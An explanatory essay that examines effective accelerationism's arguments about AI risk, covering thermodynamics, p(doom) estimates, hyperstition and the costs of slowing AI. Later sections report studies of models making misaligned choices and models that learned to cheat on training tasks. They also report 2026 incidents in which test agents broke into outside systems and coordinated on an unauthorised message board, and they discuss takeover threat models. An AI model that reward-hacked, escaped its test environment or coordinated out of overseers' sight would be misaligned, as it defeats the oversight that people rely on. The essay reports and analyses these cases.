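# Effective accelerationism on AI risk, "doomers" and "decels"

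## What is effective accelerationism, and why does it think progress should not be slowed?

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, is an online movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to advance faster. They think civilisation ought to grow, and they measure its growth roughly by the energy it captures and uses. They oppose people who want to slow AI down for fear that it could destroy humanity.

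The announcement came in May 2022 from an account called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova traces the ideas to the early Covid pandemic, when Jezos and a few other pseudonymous users held late-night voice discussions on Twitter about where the world was going. Many of them worked for large technology companies and were sick of it. Jezos later admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost".

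The account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing and machine learning at Google before leaving to found Extropic, which designs hardware for AI. Forbes published his name in December 2023 after comparing recordings of his voice. In a long interview at the end of that month, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said he had written the movement's manifesto with a co-founder who posts as "bayeslord" and remains anonymous. He also said that e/acc has "no formal org whatsoever". He puts out tweets and blog posts, and anyone who dislikes part of them can start a variant.

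During 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, both showed support for the movement by putting "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. Tan tweeted that e/acc was nonpartisan and had technological optimism at its core. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) reproduces the tweet with some amusement, since the blog belongs to an older and more radical accelerationist scene. The British philosopher Nick Land is the best-known figure of that scene. Verdon credits him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Andreessen credits him with the phrase "techno-capital machine", e/acc's name for technology, markets and people seen as one self-improving system.

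E/acc rejects an argument that goes roughly like this. Companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, and nobody has a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend. A system with almost any wrong goal would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. If it were much more capable than people, it might succeed, and humanity could lose control of its future or die out.

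That outcome is an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. The rationalists, the community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the site LessWrong, developed much of the argument. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, made AI risk one of its priorities. E/acc's name is a jab at EA. E/acc supporters call people who find the argument convincing "doomers", and anyone who wants AI or technology slowed a "decel" (short for decelerationist).

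Verdon thinks pessimism about technology is a hyperstition, a belief that becomes more likely to come true when people believe it, and he set out to spread an optimistic one. He also suspects large AI firms of using talk of danger for regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to keep competitors out. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a milder variant called d/acc, which would speed up defensive and decentralising technologies in particular.

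### From heat to capitalism

Unlike many people who are optimistic about technology, Verdon backs his optimism with a theory of the universe. The theory is set out as a list of short points in Beff Jezos's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from thermodynamics and arrives at free markets. It was published on the newsletter site Substack, where e/acc's main texts began to appear in July 2022, according to Studio Dirt.

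The first step concerns the origin of life. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter continually driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat, a process he calls dissipative adaptation. Verdon takes this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can still do useful work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy so spread out that it can't).

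On this account, evolution is a special case of thermodynamics. Two bacteria use more free energy than one, so thermodynamics favours whatever copies itself well. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale, because an intelligent animal can spot a pattern that leads to food within its own lifetime, while natural selection would need many generations.

Beff Jezos then extends the argument to groups. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and under capitalism the resources tend to flow to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence that finds energy and usefulness and puts them to work for growth. Jezos concludes that because this same process made life, minds and markets, people should have faith in it and help it along, and so follow the "will of the universe". Verdon told Fridman more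 briefly that the process that got us here "is good and we should keep it going."

### Variance, and the case against control

Verdon uses a theorem from genetics to extend the argument from physics to regulation. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In Verdon's paraphrase, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, or how widely its members differ in fitness.

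A simplified version takes only a line to derive. Let a population consist of several types, where type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ and grows at a constant rate $f_i$, and let $\bar f$ be the average growth rate. Types that grow faster than average gain share, at the rate $p_i(f_i-\bar f)$. The average therefore rises at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=\sum_i p_i\,(f_i-\bar f)^2=\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

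Suppose half of one industry grows at 3% a year and the other half at 5%, while in a second industry half shrinks at 6% and half grows at 14%. Growth averages 4% in both. As the weak firms lose share to the strong ones, the average growth rate initially rises a hundred times as fast in the second industry as in the first, because the variance in growth rates is a hundred times as large.

Beff Jezos argues that central control reduces the variance that adaptation needs, because regulators prefer uniform things, which are easier to manage. He also argues that planners use crude models of a chaotic system, that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that a few corrupt people at the top can damage everything beneath them. He concludes that when a new technology appears, people should be free to discover its uses through the market.

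The points about knowledge are respectable, and the economist Friedrich Hayek made similar ones in the 1940s without thermodynamics. Fisher's theorem adds less than it seems to. "Fitness" in the equation is just the growth rate, so the theorem means that a population comes to resemble whatever in it grows fastest, which is also true of a tumour. Selection also uses up variance. Once the fastest-growing type has taken over, the right-hand side of the equation is zero, and a monopoly can cause this without any regulation.

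The more serious problem is that failures in this model stay local. A bad type shrinks and the others continue. The AI-risk argument is about an experiment whose failure would destroy everyone else too, and no term in the equation represents that. Verdon was less absolute on the Lex Fridman Podcast than in his *Notes*. He said that the real optimum between centralisation and decentralisation "is always somewhere in the middle", and that e/acc pushes hard on one side because he thought the balance was off. He may be right, but then the right amount of control for AI is a factual question about AI, which a theorem about variance can't settle.

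### What England's physics shows

In her Citation Needed essay *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White dismisses e/acc's thermodynamics as language that "sounds scientific, even if it's nonsense". She has a point about the language, since the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem" that Verdon cites conflates three separate results: the Jarzynski equality, the Crooks fluctuation theorem and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. But England's own work is real physics and worth examining.

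Its starting point is that some changes are much easier to make than to undo. A bacterium divides in twenty minutes, while nobody has seen a newborn bacterium fall back into the exact food from which its parent built it. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, connected that lopsidedness to heat. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature $T$, which goes from a condition I (one bacterium) to a condition II (two bacteria),

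$$\frac{\langle Q\rangle}{k_BT}+\Delta S_{\text{int}}\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\pi(\mathrm{I}\to \mathrm{II})}{\pi(\mathrm{II}\to \mathrm{I})}.$$

Here $\langle Q\rangle$ is the average heat released, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $\Delta S_{\text{int}}$ is the change in the system's own entropy in units of $k_B$, and each $\pi$ is the probability of a transition within a fixed time. The left side is the total entropy produced. So the harder a change is to reverse, the more entropy it must produce, mostly by giving off heat.

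Because the underlying motion of atoms is reversible, the probability of one arrangement of atoms turning into another, divided by the probability of the reverse, is exactly $e^{Q/k_BT}$. "One bacterium" covers an enormous number of such arrangements, and averaging over them turns the equation into an inequality. For example, if a change is a million times likelier than its reverse, total entropy must rise by at least $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ units. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived the relation by a different route and judged, in *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), that England's argument rests on credible physical principles.

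England tested the inequality on the gut bacterium *E. coli*. He estimated the chance of the reverse process from the roughly 1.6 billion peptide bonds that hold the cell's proteins together. Each bond lasts about 600 years before it breaks by itself. The measured heat of a cell division was less than three times the minimum. England found it remarkable that the heat was so low, since a cell that released half as much would be close to the limit of what physics permits. This result is an odd basis for a philosophy that celebrates using more energy.

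He also compared a self-copying RNA molecule with a hypothetical DNA version. DNA is far more durable, so copying it is harder to undo and must release more heat, at least 16 kilocalories per mole against 7 for RNA. The chemical reaction supplies only about 10, so the DNA version couldn't copy itself at that speed. Physicists dispute this use of the result. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality but denies that it limits how fast replicators grow and decay. If each copy multiplied at a fixed rate $g$ and broke down into its ingredients at a fixed rate $\delta$, the entropy produced per copy in a population of $n$ copies would have to be at least $\ln(g/\delta)+\ln n$. This minimum grows without limit as the population grows, which is impossible for a real molecule, so nothing can grow and decay in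 that way.

Even on England's reading, the inequality only sets a minimum for the heat a process must give off. Giving off ten times that amount doesn't make the process more likely. The formula also compares a change with its reverse, but e/acc's argument requires a comparison between two different futures, a thriving technological civilisation and a quieter alternative.

England's later theory, the one actually called dissipative adaptation, does compare different end states. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post openly hostile to e/acc, goes through the theory term by term and finds no error in England's derivation. Four things decide which of two end states is likelier: how close each is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the path to it could run backwards, how much energy the system dissipates on the way, and how much that dissipation varies from path to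 path. More dissipation makes an end state likelier only if the other three are equal, and nobody can calculate them for anything as complicated as a planet. A comment under the post quotes England's own warning from 2015 that "we cannot generally assume that dissipation rates must always increase over time".

The theory also applies only where an outside source keeps supplying energy, as the Sun does for the Earth. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has no such source, so the theory doesn't support the idea of a "will of the universe". Even on planets, dissipation is a poor predictor of life, since Mercury is lifeless but absorbs and re-emits roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth does.

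Even if the universe did tend towards whatever makes the most entropy, life would be a poor way to make it. Black holes hold vastly more entropy than all the stars. The LessWrong author estimates that dropping a supply of nutrients into an ordinary stellar black hole creates more entropy than bacteria could make by eating it over any number of generations. Life may well spread through the galaxy, but England's equations don't imply that it will.

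### Why follow the universe at all?

Even if the physics had favoured ever-growing civilisations, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to help them grow. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about what *is* the case can't establish what *ought* to be without a value judgement. As the LessWrong author remarks, nature also had a strong tendency towards infant death, and people fought it. A reader commenting on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who, instead of treating a woman's cancer, explains how useful her nitrogen will be to the soil.

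Verdon's claim that "that process is good" is a value judgement, which he asserts without deriving it from anything. He defends it by arguing that people have no real alternative. He told Fridman that people have to obey thermodynamics, just as they have to obey gravity, whether or not they believe in it. In his view, they can join the acceleration, or they can "get left behind" and go back to the forest. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) objects to presenting a political choice as inevitable in this way.

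Verdon's comparison with gravity weakens his argument. Gravity works whether or not anyone promotes it. If acceleration were a law in that sense, decels would be harmless and e/acc would have nothing to do. But Verdon clearly fears that decels can slow progress. If they can, people have a choice, and he needs to give them a reason to choose acceleration.

"Get left behind" can be read as such a reason. Groups that restrain themselves lose to groups that don't, so before long only the unrestrained groups and their values remain. A stronger version says that the values which survive are the right ones, but that only relabels success as goodness. The modest version is better, since it needs one extra premise, that you would like to survive, and most people grant it. The argument is then practical advice about competition, and it is good advice wherever only some groups restrain themselves and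 growth doesn't itself destroy the winner.

It doesn't specify who "you" are. The *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the process could succeed by Verdon's measure with no humans left. Fridman asked him about the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI development is indeed an evolutionary process and that natural selection will favour AIs over people. Verdon answered that the market already selects for AIs that are useful to us, much as people once turned wolves into dogs. That works as long as people do the selecting, but the AI-risk argument is about what happens when they no longer do.

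## Why does e/acc say that AI doom is speculation driven by fear?

Verdon has no p(doom) and thinks nobody else should have one. When Lex Fridman asked him for one in a podcast interview, he replied that people "just throw numbers out there", that evolution has made them too prone to imagine disasters, and that doomers can't describe a plausible path from today's AI to extinction. He also thinks that talking about doom makes it more likely, and that the market will select safe AI anyway. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

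### Can anyone calculate p(doom)?

To calculate the probability properly, Verdon says, you would have to model the world as a random process and add up all its possible futures, including the ones that don't spring to mind. Nobody can do that. The world is also chaotic, in the technical sense that small uncertainties grow exponentially. If $\delta_0$ is the error in your knowledge of the present, the error after a time $t$ is roughly

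$$\delta(t)\approx\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast two nearly identical situations drift apart. A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size $\Delta$ that you can't tolerate, which happens after a time $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(\Delta/\delta_0)$.

The length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more accurately adds only 6.6 days of useful forecast.

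But the equation applies to one particular path, and only until the error is as large as the system's normal range. The range itself may be quite predictable. A meteorologist can't forecast the temperature in Montreal on a given day next July, but can safely say it will be warmer than in January. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the similar examples of forecasting a bigger economy or a hotter climate. Extinction is also a broad outcome. Many different histories could lead to it, and a forecaster needn't know which one will.

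Verdon's own example of chaos illustrates this. He was present at Google for simulations of its "quantum supremacy" experiment, in which even the biggest supercomputers couldn't work out the probability of particular outcomes. But physicists knew in advance how those probabilities would be spread overall, and they used that to check that the machine worked.

A better objection is that forecasts of AI doom have no past cases to draw on, whereas meteorologists have records of many Julys. Estimates of p(doom) are therefore personal judgements, and giving one to a decimal place implies precision it doesn't have. Optimistic forecasts about the same chaotic world are personal judgements of probability too. Verdon told Fridman that the laws of physics say the future will be "better and grander statistically", and that AI power in the hands of a few is much likelier than a disaster like the one in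 *The Terminator*. He also joked that anyone able to estimate p(doom) would be rich from trading stocks. Yet in a 2026 interview on Manifold, physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he argued for taking risks on AI by pointing out that people who stay in the stock market see their wealth compound. That is a broad forecast about a system whose details he considers unpredictable.

People who decline to put a number on the risk are still making a bet about it. As Carlsmith notes, what people do about the future often commits them to a view of it, even if they never write that view down.

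### A probability for every step

Verdon challenges doomers to trace the chain of events that ends in doom and to give "a good probability for each transition". He says that very often one of the links is unphysical or highly unlikely.

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had done almost exactly this two years earlier. His argument has six premises about the world by 2070, and he gave each one a probability on the assumption that the premises before it are true.

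| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
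| Some deployed systems do seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was therefore about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls the numbers "highly-unstable". For example, adding ten percentage points to each premise except the last gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives 2%. He invites readers to use their own figures. A reader who now considers the first two premises certain, and changes nothing else, gets almost 10%.

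None of these steps is unphysical. Verdon's complaint applies better to the story in which AI reaches human level, improves itself overnight and builds an army of nanobots. He spent years applying AI to the engineering of matter, and he told Fridman that this work is "much harder than they think" because even a brilliant machine needs many samples from nature or from a costly simulation. He expects steady exponential growth instead of a sudden leap. That's a serious objection to the nanobot story, but Carlsmith's steps don't require nanobots or a sudden leap.

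The sudden leap was also the first topic when Verdon, bayeslord and other e/acc supporters argued with the podcaster Liron Shapira on Twitter in September 2023. Shapira published the recording as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025). Shapira, who thinks doom is extremely likely and close, sums up his opponents' view as a rule that accelerating technology is always the best bet for humanity, with no exception for AI. If his summary is right, e/acc argues from the record of past technologies, while Shapira argues from what he thinks is different about AI.

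One chapter of the recording is titled "The 5% Probability of Doom by GPT-5". GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and humanity has survived, but that is only weak evidence against the 5% estimate. Consider someone who had thought a 5% risk and no risk equally likely. Survival was 95% likely if the risk was 5% and certain if there was no risk, so that person's probability for the 5% view would fall only from 50% to about 49%.

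People who accept multiplying the probabilities of the steps still disagree about whether the result is too high or too low. Yudkowsky calls one error the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so an argument looks weaker the more steps you divide it into. Six steps at 90% each come to 53%. People also forget that if the early steps come true, the world will already look alarming, which should make the later steps seem more likely. Nate Soares, an AI-risk researcher, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) that the risk is at least 5%, but thought the figure "much too low".

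Soares also thinks any one of several failures would be enough to cause catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith's model requires all six conditions to hold, a contrast that *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* draws. If three independent failures each have a 20% chance and any of them is fatal, the total risk is $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%. Carlsmith partly accepts this and regards his figure as a lower bound, since AI could seize power without all six conditions being true.

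Carlsmith admits, however, that his whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that visions of this kind generally turn out wrong. Individual steps in his argument are also open to challenge. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five problems for mathematical results that supposedly prove that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power. Carlsmith tries not to rely on AI being a perfect maximiser, but his argument depends on power-seeking being common in practice.

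Verdon's challenge was fair, but Carlsmith had already met it before Verdon made it. Carlsmith's estimate is lower than many doomers' but still high enough to worry most other people. Verdon doesn't tell Fridman which of Carlsmith's six numbers he would change, and declining to answer doesn't rebut the argument.

### The argument from fear

Verdon attributes high estimates of AI risk to people imagining frightening outcomes too readily. He says this bias evolved because ancestors who imagined predators in the bushes survived, and that neurotic people do it "all day every day". On Manifold he said that he asks worried people at parties whether they have an anxiety disorder. He laughed this off, but then agreed with Hsu that most of them do.

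He offers no evidence that a person's p(doom) rises with their anxiety. It may well do so, but we would still have to examine the person's argument to find out whether they are right, just as a doctor has to look at a hypochondriac's scan to find out whether they are ill.

People also evolved to be jumpy for a reason. A precaution with downside $C$ is worth taking against a loss $L$ with probability $p$ whenever $pL>C$. If a fire does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, a good smoke detector should go off when the chance of fire is only one in a thousand, and nearly all its alarms will be false. Verdon could fairly answer that this justifies caution but not a high p(doom), and that stopping AI would do far more harm than a false alarm in the kitchen. His case would then depend on the harms and the odds rather than on psychology.

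Hope and money bias people too. Verdon runs a company that designs AI hardware. On Manifold, he predicted that his own kind of computing would drive the next boom, and admitted that he was "obviously" biased. He also said that he had to be a "slightly insane optimist" to try reinventing the computer chip from scratch. He told Fridman that he writes his Beff Jezos posts partly to hype himself up to "unreal levels of excitement" for work. That excitement may be very useful for founding a start-up, but it also biases his view of the future.

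Carlsmith acknowledges a bias of his own, since the people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues "*heavily* selected" for worrying about it, and he has chosen to work on the subject. He says he tried to allow for this in his numbers and found it difficult.

### Can talk of doom cause it?

Verdon's most original objection is that doom is a hyperstition. "If you are obsessed with AI doom," he told Hsu, "you're actually more likely to make it happen." He argues that people who study terrible viruses may leak one, and that doomers' vivid descriptions of human-level AI persuaded the heads of AI companies that it would be an enormously valuable product. He also argues that if AIs ever come to care about their own survival, a human subculture that wants to bomb data centres will give them a reason to fight.

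The story about the companies is partly true, and some people in the AI-risk community say much the same with regret. But hyperstition is an awkward argument against worrying, because if talk can make AI dangerous, then AI can be dangerous and doom isn't a fantasy. Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Verdon compares doomers to someone made anxious by a water bottle at the edge of a table, but a person worried about the bottle would usually move it, which would keep it from falling.

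Researchers have tested another version of the idea, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers didn't intend. Language models learn from web text, including science fiction about murderous computers and essays about AI risk. Perhaps a model trained on thousands of descriptions of treacherous AI learns to behave that way.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on different text about AI. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with villains such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two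 possible actions, such as making a successor model loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
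|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most AI discussion | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What models read clearly affects how they behave, but adding millions of documents about AI behaving badly raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points, and not at all on the held-out questions. Random choice would give 50%, so the increase took the model from slightly better than chance to roughly chance. Filtering had a larger effect, but it removed neutral discussion of AI as well as negative discussion, so doomers' writing can't explain all of the difference.

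Companies train a raw model further before releasing it, and Tice and colleagues imitated this too. After this further training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included text about good AIs. The model given extra bad examples throughout its training ended up better than the ordinary one, but when the researchers added bad examples only late in training, some of the harm lasted.

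Examples of AI behaving well worked much better than leaving the subject out. Many of them describe an AI that considers doing something terrible and decides against it, and writing those requires thinking about how AI might go wrong. The researchers got some of the stories from a group called Hyperstition, a term Verdon also uses. But the tests used small models answering multiple-choice questions, and nobody knows how far the results apply to large models that act in the world.

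A related result comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and then became misaligned more generally. Ordinary safety training made the models behave in chats, but not when they carried out tasks by themselves as agents. Giving them documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad removed the wider misalignment. The same paper reports that Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger worries the problem could get worse once models think of themselves as superhuman, because people have written so darkly about superhuman AI. Hubinger, who works on AI safety, agrees with Verdon on this narrow point.

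### Wolves, dogs and markets

Verdon says he wants reliable AI and disagrees only about how to get it. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does. He expects that customers will then avoid unreliable systems, and that auditing firms will appear because buyers want proof of reliability. He thinks this pressure will tame AI much as people tamed wolves.

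Market pressure corrects many everyday faults. Companies will soon replace a customer-service bot that insults people. Carlsmith also counts market pressure and liability among the reasons a disaster might not happen, which is partly why his estimate isn't higher. But buyers can only select for what they see, and they can't distinguish a model that behaves well only when someone is checking from one that always behaves well. Liability is also limited, because nobody could sue after an extinction, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

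Dan Hendrycks argues the opposite in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to hand more and more decisions to AI, because a firm that insists on human approval for everything will lose to one that doesn't. He argues that the systems that gain the most influence may be selfish and deceptive. Besides comparing AIs to dogs, Verdon told Fridman that humans and AI together are a powerful combination and that it was "not clear" that selection would favour AI alone. It is indeed unclear, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the market will keep AI obedient.

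The debate became less abstract in 2026. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its own models entered real outside systems during tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

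These companies had strong commercial reasons to sell obedient AI, and their agents still went where they weren't supposed to go. That counts against the idea that market selection has already tamed AI agents, and is evidence for Carlsmith's premise that systems can be attractive to deploy and still misbehave in situations their makers didn't foresee.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Nobody permanently lost control of anything. Carlsmith expected "warning shots" like these, and his hope rested partly on people responding to them in time.

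They do undercut Verdon's reassurance on Manifold that today's AIs have little or no interest in preserving themselves because they are "stateless". He said they start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down, like the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories. But that hero uses his notes to hunt a man down and kill him, and agents that leave messages for one another can likewise pursue a shared aim without any of them remembering much.

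### What counts as doom

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Hsu asked Verdon what he says to people who don't care how wonderful the machines are if humans disappear. Verdon said he understood the feeling, since evolution gave everyone a wish to see their genes and ideas continue. But he wants a "substrate-agnostic" morality, which values minds equally whether they run on cells or silicon. He thinks humans will eventually die out if they never change, so the choice is between different ways of changing. On that view, conscious machines that replaced us could be our successors, and some people in e/acc wouldn't call that doom.

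This affects p(doom) directly. Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, and arrives at a p(doom) of 5%. Someone who shares all of his factual estimates but lowers that 95% to 10% would get a p(doom) of about 0.5%, even though they expect the same events.

The optimistic version also depends on the machines being conscious. Verdon's *Notes* dismiss the worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences on the grounds that evolution would put them at a disadvantage, but nobody has shown that it would. If he is wrong, the universe could fill up with very capable machines and have no conscious beings to enjoy the result.

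Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, and that AIs may one day have legitimate claims to political rights. But he objects to machines forcing the change on people who never chose it.

Verdon told Fridman that humans will most likely augment themselves with AI, as they already do with their phones, and exist alongside other AIs that have no tie to biology. He doesn't predict that AI will replace humans. He most fears a future in which a few people control all the AI.

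## Why does e/acc say that slowing AI is the greater danger?

E/acc supporters also argue that, even if AI is dangerous, slowing it down leads to deaths, hands power to a few firms and the state, lets rival countries get ahead and starts civilisation on a decline. These arguments are stronger than the ones about doomers' anxiety, and many people outside e/acc make them too.

### What a delay costs

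Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that humanity is "at a fork in the road". People can build AI, augment themselves with it and spread to other planets, or there can be a "hard cutoff", in which "we leave all the potential upside on the table". He thinks we owe the bigger future to the people who could live in it. Marc Andreessen was harsher in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, "a form of murder".

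E/acc is right to count the deaths that delay causes. If a cure arrives a year late, people die who would have lived. But anyone who counts those deaths also has to count the people AI might kill, and whether slowing AI is the greater danger depends on which number is larger.

Suppose that AI developed at full speed has a probability $p$ of causing extinction, and that a delay of $t$ years removes a fraction $r$ of that risk. Let $L$ be the lives that faster AI would save each year, $N$ the number of people alive now, and $F$ the number who will live later if humanity survives. Let $w$ be the weight you give each future person, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same as someone alive today). The delay saves more lives than it costs if

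$$p\,r\,(N+wF)>L\,t.$$

This example assumes a one-year delay, with 8 billion people alive now and 100 billion still to be born. If faster AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of the world total, the delay would lead to 10 million more deaths. The table shows how many lives the delay would save.

| Risk of extinction without a delay | Share of the risk the delay removes | Weight on future people | Expected lives saved | Worth it? |
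|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0 | 40 million | Yes |
| 5% | 1% | 0 | 4 million | No |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0 | 0.8 million | No |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 | 10.8 million | Barely |
| 5% | −2% (the delay adds risk) | 0 | −8 million | No |

A person can take doom seriously and still oppose a delay if they think it would achieve little or backfire. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause, because the most likely versions of one would set safety back a lot. One possible reason is that people learn to defend against misuse by working with real systems, according to one of the opposing views collected in Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development*.

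Verdon's appeal to future people works against him, because extinction would prevent them from ever existing, while a year's delay would only make them wait a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that for someone who gives future people full weight, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. A permanent delay, such as Verdon's "hard cutoff", would also deprive those people of their future. When Fridman asked whether there was any middle ground between a cutoff and "all systems go", Verdon replied that the market would exhibit caution, and didn't say what would be wrong with a short delay.

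### Who ends up with the AI

When Verdon worries about a few people controlling AI, he mainly has in mind what he described to Fridman as a "government backed AI cartel", which would join the state with the companies that control the flow of information. On Manifold he described how it might come about, with doomers persuading the public that ordinary people can't be trusted with AI, a world government taking over the best labs, and its single, hugely powerful system learning to "engineer consent for anything".

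He doesn't accuse most doomers of wanting this. He called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a good person, but thinks concentrated power attracts people who aren't. Andreessen drew a similar distinction in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), using the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling alcohol. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely fear AI, while his bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that shut out start-ups and open-source competitors. His venture capital firm, a16z, repeats the charge in *The Precautionary Empire* and gives it as the reason for its political programme.

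Regulatory capture does happen. A $10 million safety assessment is a negligible expense for a large company but could bankrupt a start-up. But a rule isn't bad just because companies that would profit from it support it. Some opponents of regulation also have a financial interest, since a16z invests in start-ups that would gain from light regulation. It is better to judge a particular rule by whom it would hold back.

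Verdon supports some safeguards, including liability for deployers and "reliability engineering". Fridman read him four proposals from a 2023 paper by the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and others: independent auditors inside AI labs, a third of AI research budgets spent on safety, compulsory precautions once a model shows dangerous abilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon had already endorsed liability. He left auditing to the market, called the budget share arbitrary, and didn't respond to the proposal on dangerous abilities.

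By 2026 he had softened his position slightly. He said on Manifold that some regulation might be acceptable if it worked like a central bank's interest rate, a single coarse setting that leaves the details to companies. He thought no proposal at the time had the right scope, so for now "no regulation is best".

His main remedy is open-source AI that anyone could run and improve, and that stays close behind the leaders. He also wants something like America's Second Amendment for AI computing power, so that the state can't take it away.

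He supports this with an analogy from quantum computing. Engineers protect fragile information by spreading it across many components, so that damage to a few doesn't destroy it. Likewise, a system with power spread across many organisations would survive a few corrupt ones. This is a good argument about tyranny, because a would-be tyrant has to capture most of the system, but it works badly for a technology that lets one holder harm everybody. If 20 groups each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%.

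While discussing quantum hardware with Fridman, Verdon described a limit that also applies to his own analogy. Adding quantum bits helps only if each one is reliable enough. Below that threshold, he said, "you're actually adding more errors than you remove."

### Blueprints for a fighter jet

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI-safety company Conjecture, pressed Verdon on this in a three-hour debate, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). The LessWrong post *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, by an exasperated viewer, records some of the exchanges. Verdon eventually agreed that it might be right to ban some technologies. Leahy asked whether the blueprints for an F-16 fighter should be open source, and then whether an AI that could design one should be.

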